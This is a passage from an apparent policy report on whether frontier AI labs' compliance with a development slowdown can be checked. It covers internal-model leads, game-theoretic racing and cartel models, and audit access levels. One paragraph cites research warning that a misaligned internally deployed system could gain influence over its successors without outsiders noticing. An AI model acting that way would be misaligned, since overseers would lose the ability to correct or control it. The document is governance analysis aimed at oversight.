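A one-month lead is therefore modest, while a six-month lead is substantial. When progress was slower, the same lead meant a smaller gap in capability. In its original study, in March 2025, METR estimated that the length of tasks models could complete doubled around every seven months. At that rate, a model six months ahead would have been able to complete tasks about 1.8 times as long.

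The calculation assumes that internal models follow the public trend, so a lab's best unreleased model today matches what the best public model will be after the lead time has passed. This is reasonable if labs release every model after the same delay, because internal capabilities then follow the same curve as public ones, but earlier. If the delay changes, the two grow at different rates. If it grows from one month to four over a year, the models released that year represent only nine months of internal progress, and the internal doubling time is 2.7 months. If it shrinks from four months to one, the same releases represent 15 months of progress, and the internal doubling time is 4.5 months. Outsiders who see only release dates cannot tell which is happening.

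METR's regular measurements cannot show how far ahead internal models are, because METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public. It added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, 73 days after Anthropic's staff had started using the model. METR has looked inside one lab, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) used a chart from that assessment to calculate that two of Anthropic's internal models were only about three weeks of progress ahead of public models with the same date. dprkay is guessing which models the chart shows, but if the calculation is right, a lab's internal version of a model can be barely better than the one it sells.

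The multiples in the table are more reliable than the hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put the six-month multiple between 2.9 and 3.6, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same multiple can also be harder to achieve at longer horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

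METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and most real work isn't like that, so a horizon of 58 hours doesn't mean that a lab can leave its model to do a week of research unsupervised. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason to doubt that a four-month lead on benchmarks lets a lab do its research twice as fast.

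### Abilities that only the lab knows about

A trend line averages over many tasks, so an unreleased model may be far ahead of it in one field. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but both are rushing to move their own systems to newer standards by the first half of 2027.

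The public knows this because the companies decided, in consultation with the US government, to announce it. They said only that the discoveries were made "in recent months" and are withholding the exact dates and their methods. This secrecy is sensible, since the details would help attackers, but it prevents outsiders from working out how long the models have had this ability or how far they exceed public ones. A standards body that waited for labs to submit models for release would have had no earlier warning than the public. The government did know earlier, which is some reason to think that Hassabis's original design, with its role for federal agencies, would have been better informed than SAFA.

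Labs can also take a while to find out what their own models can do. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Anthropic published these results five months after its staff first had the model, and 16 weeks after its partners did. Assessors given 30 days with the model might well have missed both attacks.

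### How much the labs use their models

The amount of internal use matters most for recursive self-improvement, and outsiders know least about it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues that companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can use them. If those systems automate AI research, a company could advance very quickly while its public products showed little sign of it. The paper warns that a misaligned system could gain influence over its successors in this way, or that a small group could acquire enormous power without the rest of society noticing. It recommends that labs write policies on who may use internal models and for what, and share some of this information with governments.

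Earlier writers had little data on how much research AI was doing. OpenAI's September report supplies some, and Fortune (2026) called the picture "unusually granular". By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

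These figures show that use can grow severalfold in a few months without any corresponding public event. They don't show that OpenAI's research was going three or four times as fast, because over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. In OpenAI's November follow-up, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the process of running trained models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

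OpenAI's published numbers also don't separate unreleased models from released ones. The Rundown AI notes that the September report does not isolate what Astra contributed, and a rule such as the waiting period would depend on that information. OpenAI says labs should have to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly, but it publishes these numbers by choice and could stop at any time.

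### What outsiders can infer

Outsiders can learn a fair amount about frontier labs from public evidence, so the secrecy may matter less than it seems. The labs publish results, sell products and advertise for staff, and their data centres are large enough to photograph from space. OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing to sell shares to the public, so they will have to tell investors about important risks. Epoch AI, a research group, used public benchmarks to test whether AI progress had sped up, and found an acceleration on three measures. It warns that these measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically, and that progress elsewhere may not have accelerated as much.

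Rival labs can infer more about each other's internal models than the public can, because they know what their own models can do. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found cryptographic weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that neither was far ahead in that field. A lab that has just gained a new ability has reason to suspect that its closest competitor has it too, or soon will.

These methods are good for estimating roughly where a lab stands, but much less useful for checking that it has kept to a limit, because no product or paper can show that the lab has nothing stronger in-house. Later releases may expose a violation, but only after a delay. If a lab broke an agreement on the first day and released the resulting model four months later, that would be enough time for a full doubling on METR's trend.

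Outsiders also struggle to learn why a lab is progressing as fast as it is. Mythos Preview improved on its predecessors by more than the earlier trend would predict. Anthropic attributed this to factors other than AI speeding up its research, but was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any previous model. If the company that trained the model is unsure, people working from its benchmark scores are unlikely to be able to tell.

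Construction and hiring are even less specific evidence. A data centre's size limits how much computing a lab can do there, but outsiders can learn little from it about which models the lab is working on. OpenAI reports that in August it restricted work on Astra after finding signs that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2% as researchers moved to them. Because those other models had a much larger share to begin with, the increase made up for about 85% of the fall, and the total for the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed hardly changed. Measuring the electricity going into its data centres that week would probably not have revealed the shift.

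## Whether an agreement can hold when labs cannot check one another

Premise 3 is that labs will not keep to limits if they cannot check whether other labs are complying. Whether that is right depends on why a lab would break a limit. It might race only because it expects its rivals to race, or it might want to race even if it knew that every rival was holding back.

Hassabis's clause about "coordinating a slowdown" could mean either of two tasks. One is coordination in the narrow sense, which is helping labs that race out of fear to act together. These labs need reassurance, and a trusted go-between can often do the job. The other is enforcement, which deters labs that race for gain by making them expect a penalty. Enforcement normally requires someone to find out what a lab is doing, so a body that cannot look inside the labs is much better suited to coordination.

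### Two games

Two small games show the difference. Labs A and B have each promised to slow down, and each must choose whether to keep that promise without seeing the other's choice. Each cell of the tables lists A's payoff first and B's second. Higher numbers are better.

This is an assurance game:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 10, 10 | 1, 8 |
| A races | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B slows, A gets 10 by slowing and only 8 by racing, so it wants to keep its promise. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 4 by racing, so it wants to race too. Two outcomes are stable, both labs slowing and both labs racing, and the labs prefer the first.

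A's choice therefore depends on *x*, the probability it assigns to B slowing. Slowing gives A an average of 10*x* + 1(1 − *x*), and racing gives it 8*x* + 4(1 − *x*), so slowing is better when *x* is above 0.6. Inspection would be one way to raise *x* above 0.6, but a public promise or a good record might also do it.

Changing one number, the payoff for racing alone, from 8 to 15 turns this into a prisoner's dilemma:

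| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 10, 10 | 1, 15 |
| A races | 15, 1 | 4, 4 |

Now each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race and get 4, although both would prefer 10. Reassurance doesn't help, because if A were certain that B would slow, A could gain 5 by racing.

### Which game the labs are playing

The heads of the labs have said repeatedly that they would like to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 in which an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In September, Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work without making them lose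 their commercial advantage. Altman welcomed Amodei's plan to put outside evaluators inside the labs and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

If they are sincere, these executives prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. But both tables include that preference, since 10 is better than 4 in each. To tell which game they are in, we would need to know what a lab would do if it were sure its rivals were slowing and nobody would catch it racing. Hassabis's answer comes closest to showing this, because the question assumed that everyone else would pause, but advocating a pause is much easier than carrying one out.

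The labs' actions are better evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they have delayed work on new models without a binding agreement. These delays are hard to reconcile with a simple prisoner's dilemma, in which a lab never slows down alone. But the delays were short, and Anthropic will adopt the longer waiting period it proposes only if its competitors do.

Commercial and political pressures work against a slowdown agreement. ABC News lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and a White House that does not want to lose its lead over China. Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing potentially record-breaking share offerings, although OpenAI said it would hold off this year while it continued its safety work. Investors will presumably pay more for a company they expect to stay ahead, which gives each lab more reason to race on its own.

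The risk of catastrophe also affects a lab's incentive to race, because a lab that causes one would soon lose the benefit of its lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the usual prisoner's dilemma argument for racing. It argues that racing increases several risks, may bring smaller benefits than supporters think, and makes opponents more likely to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does if the risk of disaster is low relative to the profit from further development. If the risk is high enough, the firm prefers to stop when its rival stops, so the two face a coordination problem.

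Two labs that disagree about the danger may have different payoffs. If lab A prefers to slow down as long as lab B does too (an assurance game), but B prefers to race whatever A does (a prisoner's dilemma), B will race, and A will race because it expects B to. The least worried lab can therefore cause an agreement among all the others to fail.

The size of the slowdown also matters. In a passage about rival countries quoted by ABC News, Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. By the same reasoning, a lab would gain little by secretly breaking a mild limit. The evidence is thin, but short delays look more like an assurance game, in which each lab prefers to comply if the others do. Long delays look more like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab gains by cheating whatever the others do.

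### How likely detection has to be

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, labs may keep their promises if they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose they agree that each will slow down in every period, and that if either catches the other cheating, both will race from then on. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Whether it works depends on five quantities:

- *c* is a lab's payoff per period while both show restraint.
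- *d* is its payoff in a period when it secretly cheats.
- *p* is its payoff per period after the agreement collapses.
- *δ* is the weight it gives to the next period, between 0 and 1.
- *q* is the chance per period that its rival detects cheating.

An honest lab gets *c* in every period, and the total value of this stream is

c + δc + δ²c + … = c / (1 − δ)

A lab that cheats for one period gains *d* − *c* immediately. With probability *q* its rival notices, and from the next period on the lab gets *p* instead of *c*. The expected cost of this is δq(c − p) / (1 − δ). Restraint holds if the cost is at least as large as the gain:

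δq(c − p) / (1 − δ) ≥ d − c

Rearranging gives the minimum chance of detection:

q ≥ (1 − δ)(d − c) / (δ(c − p))

A lab that intends to cheat in every period until its rival catches it faces the same threshold.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, *c* is 10, *d* is 15 and *p* is 4. If *δ* is 0.9, the minimum chance of exposure per period is 0.5 / 5.4, or about 0.09. If a period is a month, a 50% chance of exposure within six months would be enough, since that is about 11% a month. This is far short of perfect inspection, and outsiders might achieve it using product releases, leaks and departing staff.

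The result is very sensitive to the temptation to cheat and to how much the lab cares about the future:

| Payoff from cheating | Minimum *q* if δ = 0.9 | Minimum *q* if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| d = 15 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| d = 30 | 0.37 | 3.33 |

In the bottom right-hand case, the required probability of detection is above 1, so no inspection is enough. Even if the rival is certain to detect cheating, the cheater keeps one period's winnings, which are worth more to it than everything it loses afterwards.

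If the winner of the race gains an advantage that rivals cannot undo, *d* rises and *δ* falls, which moves the labs towards that corner of the table. The weight *δ* falls because it includes the chance that there will be a next period in which rivals can retaliate. A lab that expects to win outright within a few months has little reason to fear that the agreement will collapse afterwards. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models countries racing to build superintelligence, includes a "winner's advantage" that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes all. This advantage depends partly on how quickly winning would bring military superiority.

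Fear of disaster has the opposite effect because it lowers *p*. If the labs expect an open race to end so badly that *p* is −20 instead of 4, the minimum in the worst case falls from 3.33 to 0.67, and inspection can work again if it is good. So a decisive prize rules out an agreement only if the labs want it more than they fear the race.

Another approach is to raise *c* by making membership worth more. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which a country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement. When technological dominance is very valuable, though, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

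### How long a lab can hide its progress

A rival that judges by released models may have no chance of catching a cheat for months and then a very good one. If exposure is certain but takes *L* periods, restraint holds when

δ^L ≥ (d − c) / (d − p)

With *δ* at 0.9 a month, the labs can tolerate a delay of seven months if *d* is 15, but only two months if *d* is 30. Recent models have reached some outsiders within a few months. That might be soon enough to protect a mild agreement, but not one that is very profitable to break. A lab that never releases its forbidden model avoids this check.

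*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this delay in a fuller model. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below their top speed. When the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's rises. "Pacing" here means developing exactly as fast as safety research allows.

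If the risk is low, either firm gains by racing, so pacing cannot last, however short the delay before internal models become public. If the risk is very high, pacing can last however long the delay, because a firm would not want to race even if nobody could respond. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing can last only if the delay is below a certain limit. A firm can race in secret until its first illicit model becomes public, and by then it has a lead that its rival can never close, because both have the same top speed.

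The longest delay that pacing can survive rises steeply with the danger. This calculation uses the profit, discount and safety figures from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, and assumes a constant rate of disaster whenever capability is ahead of safety. Pacing is impossible when this rate is below 0.5 and can survive any delay when it is above 1. The longest delay is 0.09 units of time at a rate of 0.6 and 0.61 at a rate of 0.9, about seven times as long.

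This contradicts premise 3 as a general claim, because it describes labs that keep to a limit although they cannot check one another. It also supports the premise in a wide range of cases, and Fudenberg and Koh conclude that labs could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators. Even where pacing can last, racing can also last, because with any delay at all, both firms will race if each expects the other to. A standards body could still help labs in that position by giving them a reason to expect restraint from each other.

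### What cartels do about cheating

Economists have for decades studied secret cheating in cartels, groups of companies that agree to keep prices high. Each member wants the others to keep to the agreed price while it secretly offers discounts to take their customers. AI labs that agree to slow down would face a similar problem.

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argues that no cartel can neglect enforcement, because a member who can break the agreement secretly will profit from it. He treats enforcement as mostly a matter of detection, since once the other members know about a discount they match it, and it stops being profitable. A cartel that detects discounts slowly and incompletely has to either set a price only a little above the competitive one, so that members have little reason to cheat, or limit the agreement to areas where it can detect cheating efficiently.

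AI labs could likewise agree to a mild slowdown or restrict something visible, such as releases. But a lab that discovers a rival's secret training run may need months to catch up, whereas a company can match a rival's discount the same day. Exposure alone therefore deters labs less than it deters Stigler's price-cutters.

Discounts are hard to keep secret because many customers have to know about them. Stigler calculates that if each discount has a 1% chance of reaching a rival, a seller that gives discounts to 100 customers has a 63% chance of exposure. Likewise, if 100 staff know that their lab is breaking an agreement, and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it, the violation will probably come out. But staff may not act independently, and a lab can restrict what each of them knows.

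Cartel members also look for indirect signs of cheating, mainly customers who leave for a competitor. Some customers switch for innocent reasons, so a member has to decide how many losses are suspicious. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game. If chance would predict about 15 losses in 50 rounds, a player who loses 20 may just be unlucky, but one who loses 400 out of 1,000 should suspect the die.

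Cheating is easier to detect with more observations. In one of Stigler's calculations, two sellers compete and customers return to their usual seller 95% of the time. With 20 customers, a cheat can increase its sales by 6.9% before its rival should suspect anything. With 400 customers, it can gain only 1.5%. Labs release just a few frontier models a year, so a rival that can observe only those releases is closer to the seller with 20 customers.

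Stigler notes that some cartels got only limited assurance from examining their members' accounts, because the reliable evidence was the price that buyers had actually paid. He considers fixed market shares the ideal method where members can inspect one another's output cheaply. The closest equivalent for labs would be a cap on research computing, checked by inspecting the chips.

### When an honest agreement breaks down

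The monitoring condition above assumes that labs never accuse an honest rival. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel in which such mistakes are possible. Its members cannot see how much the others produce, only the market price, which falls if someone secretly produces more but also if demand is weak. The members therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, everyone produces at the competitive level for a fixed time and then returns to the agreement.

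In equilibrium no cartel member cheats, yet price wars break out whenever demand is weak enough. Members know that the others probably haven't cheated, but they have to punish low prices because otherwise cheating would be safe.

False alarms can go into the monitoring condition too. Let *f* be the chance per period that a false alarm ends an honest agreement for good. The condition becomes

q − f ≥ (1 − δ + δf)(d − c) / (δ(c − p))

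With *c* = 10, *d* = 15, *p* = 4 and *δ* = 0.9, a 5% chance of a false alarm roughly doubles the minimum *q*, from 0.09 to 0.18, because false alarms make honesty less rewarding. Even if everyone is honest, the agreement lasts only 20 periods on average. Green and Porter's temporary punishments are less severe than a permanent collapse, but a lab could still do permanent harm by training a dangerous model during a temporary return to racing.

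AI development produces a lot of ambiguous evidence about compliance. A competitor that releases a surprisingly good model may have broken a computing cap or found a better method. Even Anthropic was not entirely sure why its own Mythos Preview had improved so much.

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed a wide range of empirical studies and concluded that many cartels last even though their members have an incentive to cheat. Cheating and poor monitoring do destroy some cartels, but new competitors and the difficulty of adjusting the agreement to changing conditions are bigger problems. Both would affect a slowdown among AI labs, since a developer outside the agreement could catch up, and a limit that seemed reasonable when it was set might be obsolete within months.

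### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) conclude in *Racing to the Precipice* that better information can make a race more dangerous, whereas it has helped in the cases discussed so far. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, and its level of safety is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

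Two other quantities matter. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The range of capability, *μ*, measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. Each team's capability falls at random between 0 and *μ*. The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Situation | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
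|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Risk is lowest in both situations when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. If all capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead, while a leader with a large advantage can be careful without losing its lead. Making capabilities public is less safe than keeping them private when *e* is 1 and *μ* is 2, but safer when both are 0.5, so even in this model secrecy does not always reduce risk.

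Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relax the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. They give the weaker side some chance, which depends on the decisiveness of the race, *m*. If *k* is a side's capability minus its safety, then

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k_A − k_B)))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. When *m* is 0, each side has an even chance regardless of its score, and small leads matter more as *m* grows.

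Public information is then more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, this happens once decisiveness, *m*, reaches 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. At lower values of *m*, the benefit of learning that a rival is far behind outweighs the danger of learning that it is close.

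The Cold War offers examples of how information about a rival could slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own rapidly. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have slowed that race. But the launch of Sputnik, which revealed how advanced the Soviet satellite programme was, led President Eisenhower to give a neglected American project higher priority.

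In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind tended to choose the unsafe option. A public ranking of labs' internal models could likewise push trailing labs toward unsafe development.

These results are a weaker objection to inspection than they may seem. Neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Emery-Xu and colleagues model an agreement that anyone could break. They study what happens when rivals learn how capable the others are, whereas labs in an agreement need to learn only whether the others are complying. An inspector could in principle confirm that every lab was under a limit without revealing which was ahead.

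However, a limited ability to check for compliance can make an agreement harder to keep than no ability at all. In part of *Racing to Ruin*, each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. A firm can stop on an agreed date, or keep racing until it gets confirmation that its rival has stopped. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting, so both firms may wait, and then neither stops. In one numerical example, an agreement to stop on a common date can work when news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. It fails when the average delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3. Below about 0.6, it can work again, because a firm that stops first can count on a quick response.

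### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a practical scheme in which developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development and notifies the other developers, who pause related work. The developers then analyse the dangerous capability, put precautions in place, and resume only once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

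An advantage of this scheme is that a failed test gives everyone the same reason to stop at the same time. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in who makes the labs pause. Each also needs somebody to be able to find out certain facts:

| Version | Why a lab would pause | What somebody must be able to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | The public must learn that a model failed and whether its developer paused |
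| Collective agreement | A promise to the other developers | Each developer must learn of the others' failed tests and whether they paused |
| Shared auditor | A promise to pause if any member's model fails the auditor's tests | The auditor must have access to the models, and somebody must check the pause |
| Legal requirement | The law | The authorities must be able to find models that a lab has not tested and work that it has not stopped |

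The voluntary version depends most on a lab's honesty, because a lab that runs its own tests has a reason to make them easy or to delay testing a model it expects to fail. A collective agreement gives competitors a clearer right to complain, but they still depend on each other's reports. A shared auditor largely solves the problem of dishonest test results. However, while testing a model can show that the labs should pause, it can't confirm that they have done so.

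Hassabis's standards body would be closest to the version with a shared auditor. But it would test models so late that a lab might have used a dangerous one for months before anyone told the others to pause. Alaga and Schuett consider the scheme promising but see practical and legal obstacles, especially antitrust law.

### What a body can do without inspection

Premise 3 is too strong as a general claim. Labs that cannot check one another can still keep to agreed limits if they fear a race enough, or if the reward for cheating is small and cheating is likely to be exposed. A standards body that cannot inspect models could make compliance more likely in three ways.

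A standards body could write one common rule for what counts as slowing down. Without one, a lab that honestly follows its own interpretation may appear to a competitor to be cheating. A precise rule would reduce these false alarms. The body could also revise the rule as models changed, which would help because many cartels break up when they fail to adjust their agreements to new conditions.

The body could also set the date when the rule takes effect, so that no lab would have to go first and hope the others followed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when trust is middling, firms are willing to stop together but not alone, so a common date would help them do so. The body could also make the slowdown short and renewable, so that a lab that doubted its rivals would risk only a few weeks at a time.

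Finally, the body could publish each lab's promise and name an executive responsible for keeping it. In the assurance game, this could raise each lab's confidence in the others above the 60% it needs. Employees would also know exactly what their lab had agreed to, and some of those who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter would probably object if they saw it breaking the promise.

None of these measures would stop a lab from cheating if it believed a few months of secret work could win it a decisive advantage. Without inspection, the standards body would do best to ask for little, as Stigler advised weak cartels to do. Published promises might well be enough to keep labs to a two-week waiting period, but each lab would gain far more by cheating on a year-long cap on research computing.

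## What each degree of access can establish

Labs might well keep a two-week promise that nobody checks. If a slowdown is more profitable to break, a standards body needs evidence of what each lab is doing, and premise 4 is that it cannot get that evidence. Whether it can get the evidence depends partly on which facts it needs, because labs guard some facts much more closely than others.

To check all six forms of slowdown, the body would need to know which frontier models a lab has, when the lab trained them, how capable they are, what staff use them for, and how the lab divides its computing between research and other uses. It would also need some assurance that the lab had left nothing out. It would not need to know why one lab's training methods work better than another's, and it would rarely need to examine a model's weights.

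### Seeing a model and seeing a lab

Most research on auditors' access concerns finding flaws in models. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors miss a lot if they can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, which is called "black-box" access. They can find failures this way, but no number of queries can show that there are none.

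With "white-box" access, auditors can examine a model's weights and internal calculations, and can train the model further. To find out whether a model panders to its users' politics, auditors limited to queries can only collect examples, while those with white-box access can also check whether the internal calculations carry any trace of a user's claim to be liberal or conservative. If they find none, they have much stronger evidence that the model does not pander in this way. Further training can also bring out dangerous abilities that the developer tried to suppress.

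Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box" access to mean access to information about how a developer made and deployed a model, such as its code, training data, documentation and internal test results. This differs in kind from access to the model itself. In their comparison of techniques, an auditor with complete white-box access still cannot evaluate the developer's methods or data. The weights also contain no record of who has used the model, or for what.

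Both kinds of access are valuable for finding flaws, but outside-the-box access usually matters more for checking a slowdown. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about a particular system and avoids some of the risks of stronger access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more. To check a slowdown, they need more whenever the promise concerns the lab's conduct rather than the model's behaviour.

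*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal from the auditing institute AVERI and many collaborators, extends the audit to the whole company. It proposes that auditors cover internal deployment, because a model can cause harm without leaving the lab. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence an audit can provide. At AAL-1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more private information, rely less on the company's claims and assess risks across the company. At AAL-4, they could rule out any significant deception.

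Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, so a standards body that insisted on certainty would have to wait. But deterrence often requires much less than certainty. In the milder of the two prisoner's dilemmas above, a 9% chance of exposure per month was enough. AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs, might well make exposure that likely.

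### Tests and advance notice

At minimum, a standards body could ask to query a model that a lab submits, as in Hassabis's plan. It would learn roughly what that model can do, but it would have to trust the lab that this is the same model the lab sells or uses, and that the lab has nothing stronger. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* that outsiders currently cannot confirm either that the inspected system is the one they are using or that a test transcript is complete. The lab gives up little by granting this access, since it intends to let customers query the model within weeks anyway.

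The body could also ask labs for advance notice of large training runs, including the planned start date and amount of computing. It would then learn about a model months before release. If a lab filed its plans early enough, the filing would also be evidence of when a postponed run would otherwise have started. This evidence is most reliable when it predates any talk of a slowdown, because labs that expect credit for postponing runs have a reason to file start dates they never intended to meet.

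Everything in such a notice is the lab's own account, and the body would have no way of knowing about a run the lab did not report. It might also miss months of reinforcement learning on an existing model, unless the rules counted that as a new run. Giving notice puts no model weights at risk, but the size and date of a run would help a rival predict the lab's next release, so the lab would want the body to keep both secret.

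### A register of internal models

A register would list each internal model, when the lab began using it, how it scored on agreed tests, and which teams could use it for what. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a good way to identify the models. Before using a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), the lab would file its hash with an auditor.

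A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a model's weights. If the lab changes even one weight, the hash changes, but nobody can work out the weights from the hash. A lab can therefore commit itself to a particular model without showing it to anyone. If an assessor later calculates the hash of the model running on the lab's servers and gets the same result, that model is the one the lab committed to.

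A filed hash proves that a model existed by the filing date, but not that it was new. This is not a problem for a waiting period that starts at filing, because a lab that files a month late has to wait a month longer, unless it is already using the model in secret.

The body would still have to take the lab's word for how staff used each model and that it had no others. The hashes would reveal nothing useful to a thief, but the rest of the register would be sensitive, since a rival could learn from it how far ahead the lab was and which team had the best model.

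### Accounts of computing use

Larsen and Dean, who propose the cap on research computing, also describe how an auditor could check it. The lab would keep a database of every job run on its chips, including the chip type, time and chip-hours. For research jobs, it would also record the owner, code and datasets. For each internal use of a model, it would record which model ran, whether the output went into training, and which research jobs the model launched. It would keep transcripts except where it had promised not to retain the data.

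The lab would then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. A third-party auditor would check the totals. The lab would also describe about 30 projects that it had classed as something other than capabilities research. It would pick these at random, with projects that used more computing power more likely to be chosen. This would make it risky to disguise one large training run as safety work.

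Larsen and Dean do not think this basic version would hold up under the pressure of a real slowdown. They argue that auditors could limit the error to about 6% with further measures. If that means 6% of all the lab's computing, a lab that reported using 15% for capabilities research might actually be using 21%, two-fifths more than it reported. An error that size would weaken a cap considerably, but the audit would still be far better than no check.

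Lifland explains that auditors have to establish both that the jobs they can see match the lab's account and that the lab has no hidden computing. Access to the database helps only with the first.

The published percentages reveal little, but the auditor who produces them would see much more. The code and datasets for a lab's experiments show which research ideas it is pursuing, and a competitor might find those ideas more useful than the weights of a model that will be out of date in six months. The auditor might also see customers' conversations, which gives labs a legitimate reason to resist the audit besides protecting trade secrets.

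### Weights and unfinished models

If the body could test checkpoints during training, it could see whether an unfinished model had passed a capability ceiling. It could also compare checkpoints to estimate how fast a lab was progressing, without waiting for releases. With white-box access, it could train a copy further to see whether the model was hiding abilities that ordinary tests had missed.

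Even access to a model's weights would not reveal whether the lab had shown the standards body its best model, or whether researchers were using that model to design the next one. This access also carries the greatest security risk, because someone who copies the weights has the model.

Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce the risk. Assessors could work through an interface that runs their tests on the lab's servers. In principle, this would allow every white-box technique in their comparison except copying the weights. Designing such an interface is still an open research problem, partly because a thief could reconstruct weights from some internal measurements. Assessors could also work in a secure room at the lab. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, with a staff of more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

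### Records, logs and interviews

Some facts can be learned only from a company's documents and employees. A body that wanted to know why a lab had postponed a training run could read the lab's planning documents and ask its engineers whether the data centre was ready. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to see governance records and interview staff, as well as get information about training and computing.

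Interviews can reveal things that the lab's systems don't record, such as a manager's instruction to label a project as safety research. The assessors would have to trust that staff felt free to answer honestly, and that nobody had edited the records. A lab can mislead them more easily with one false summary than with months of messages, schedules and logs that all have to agree.

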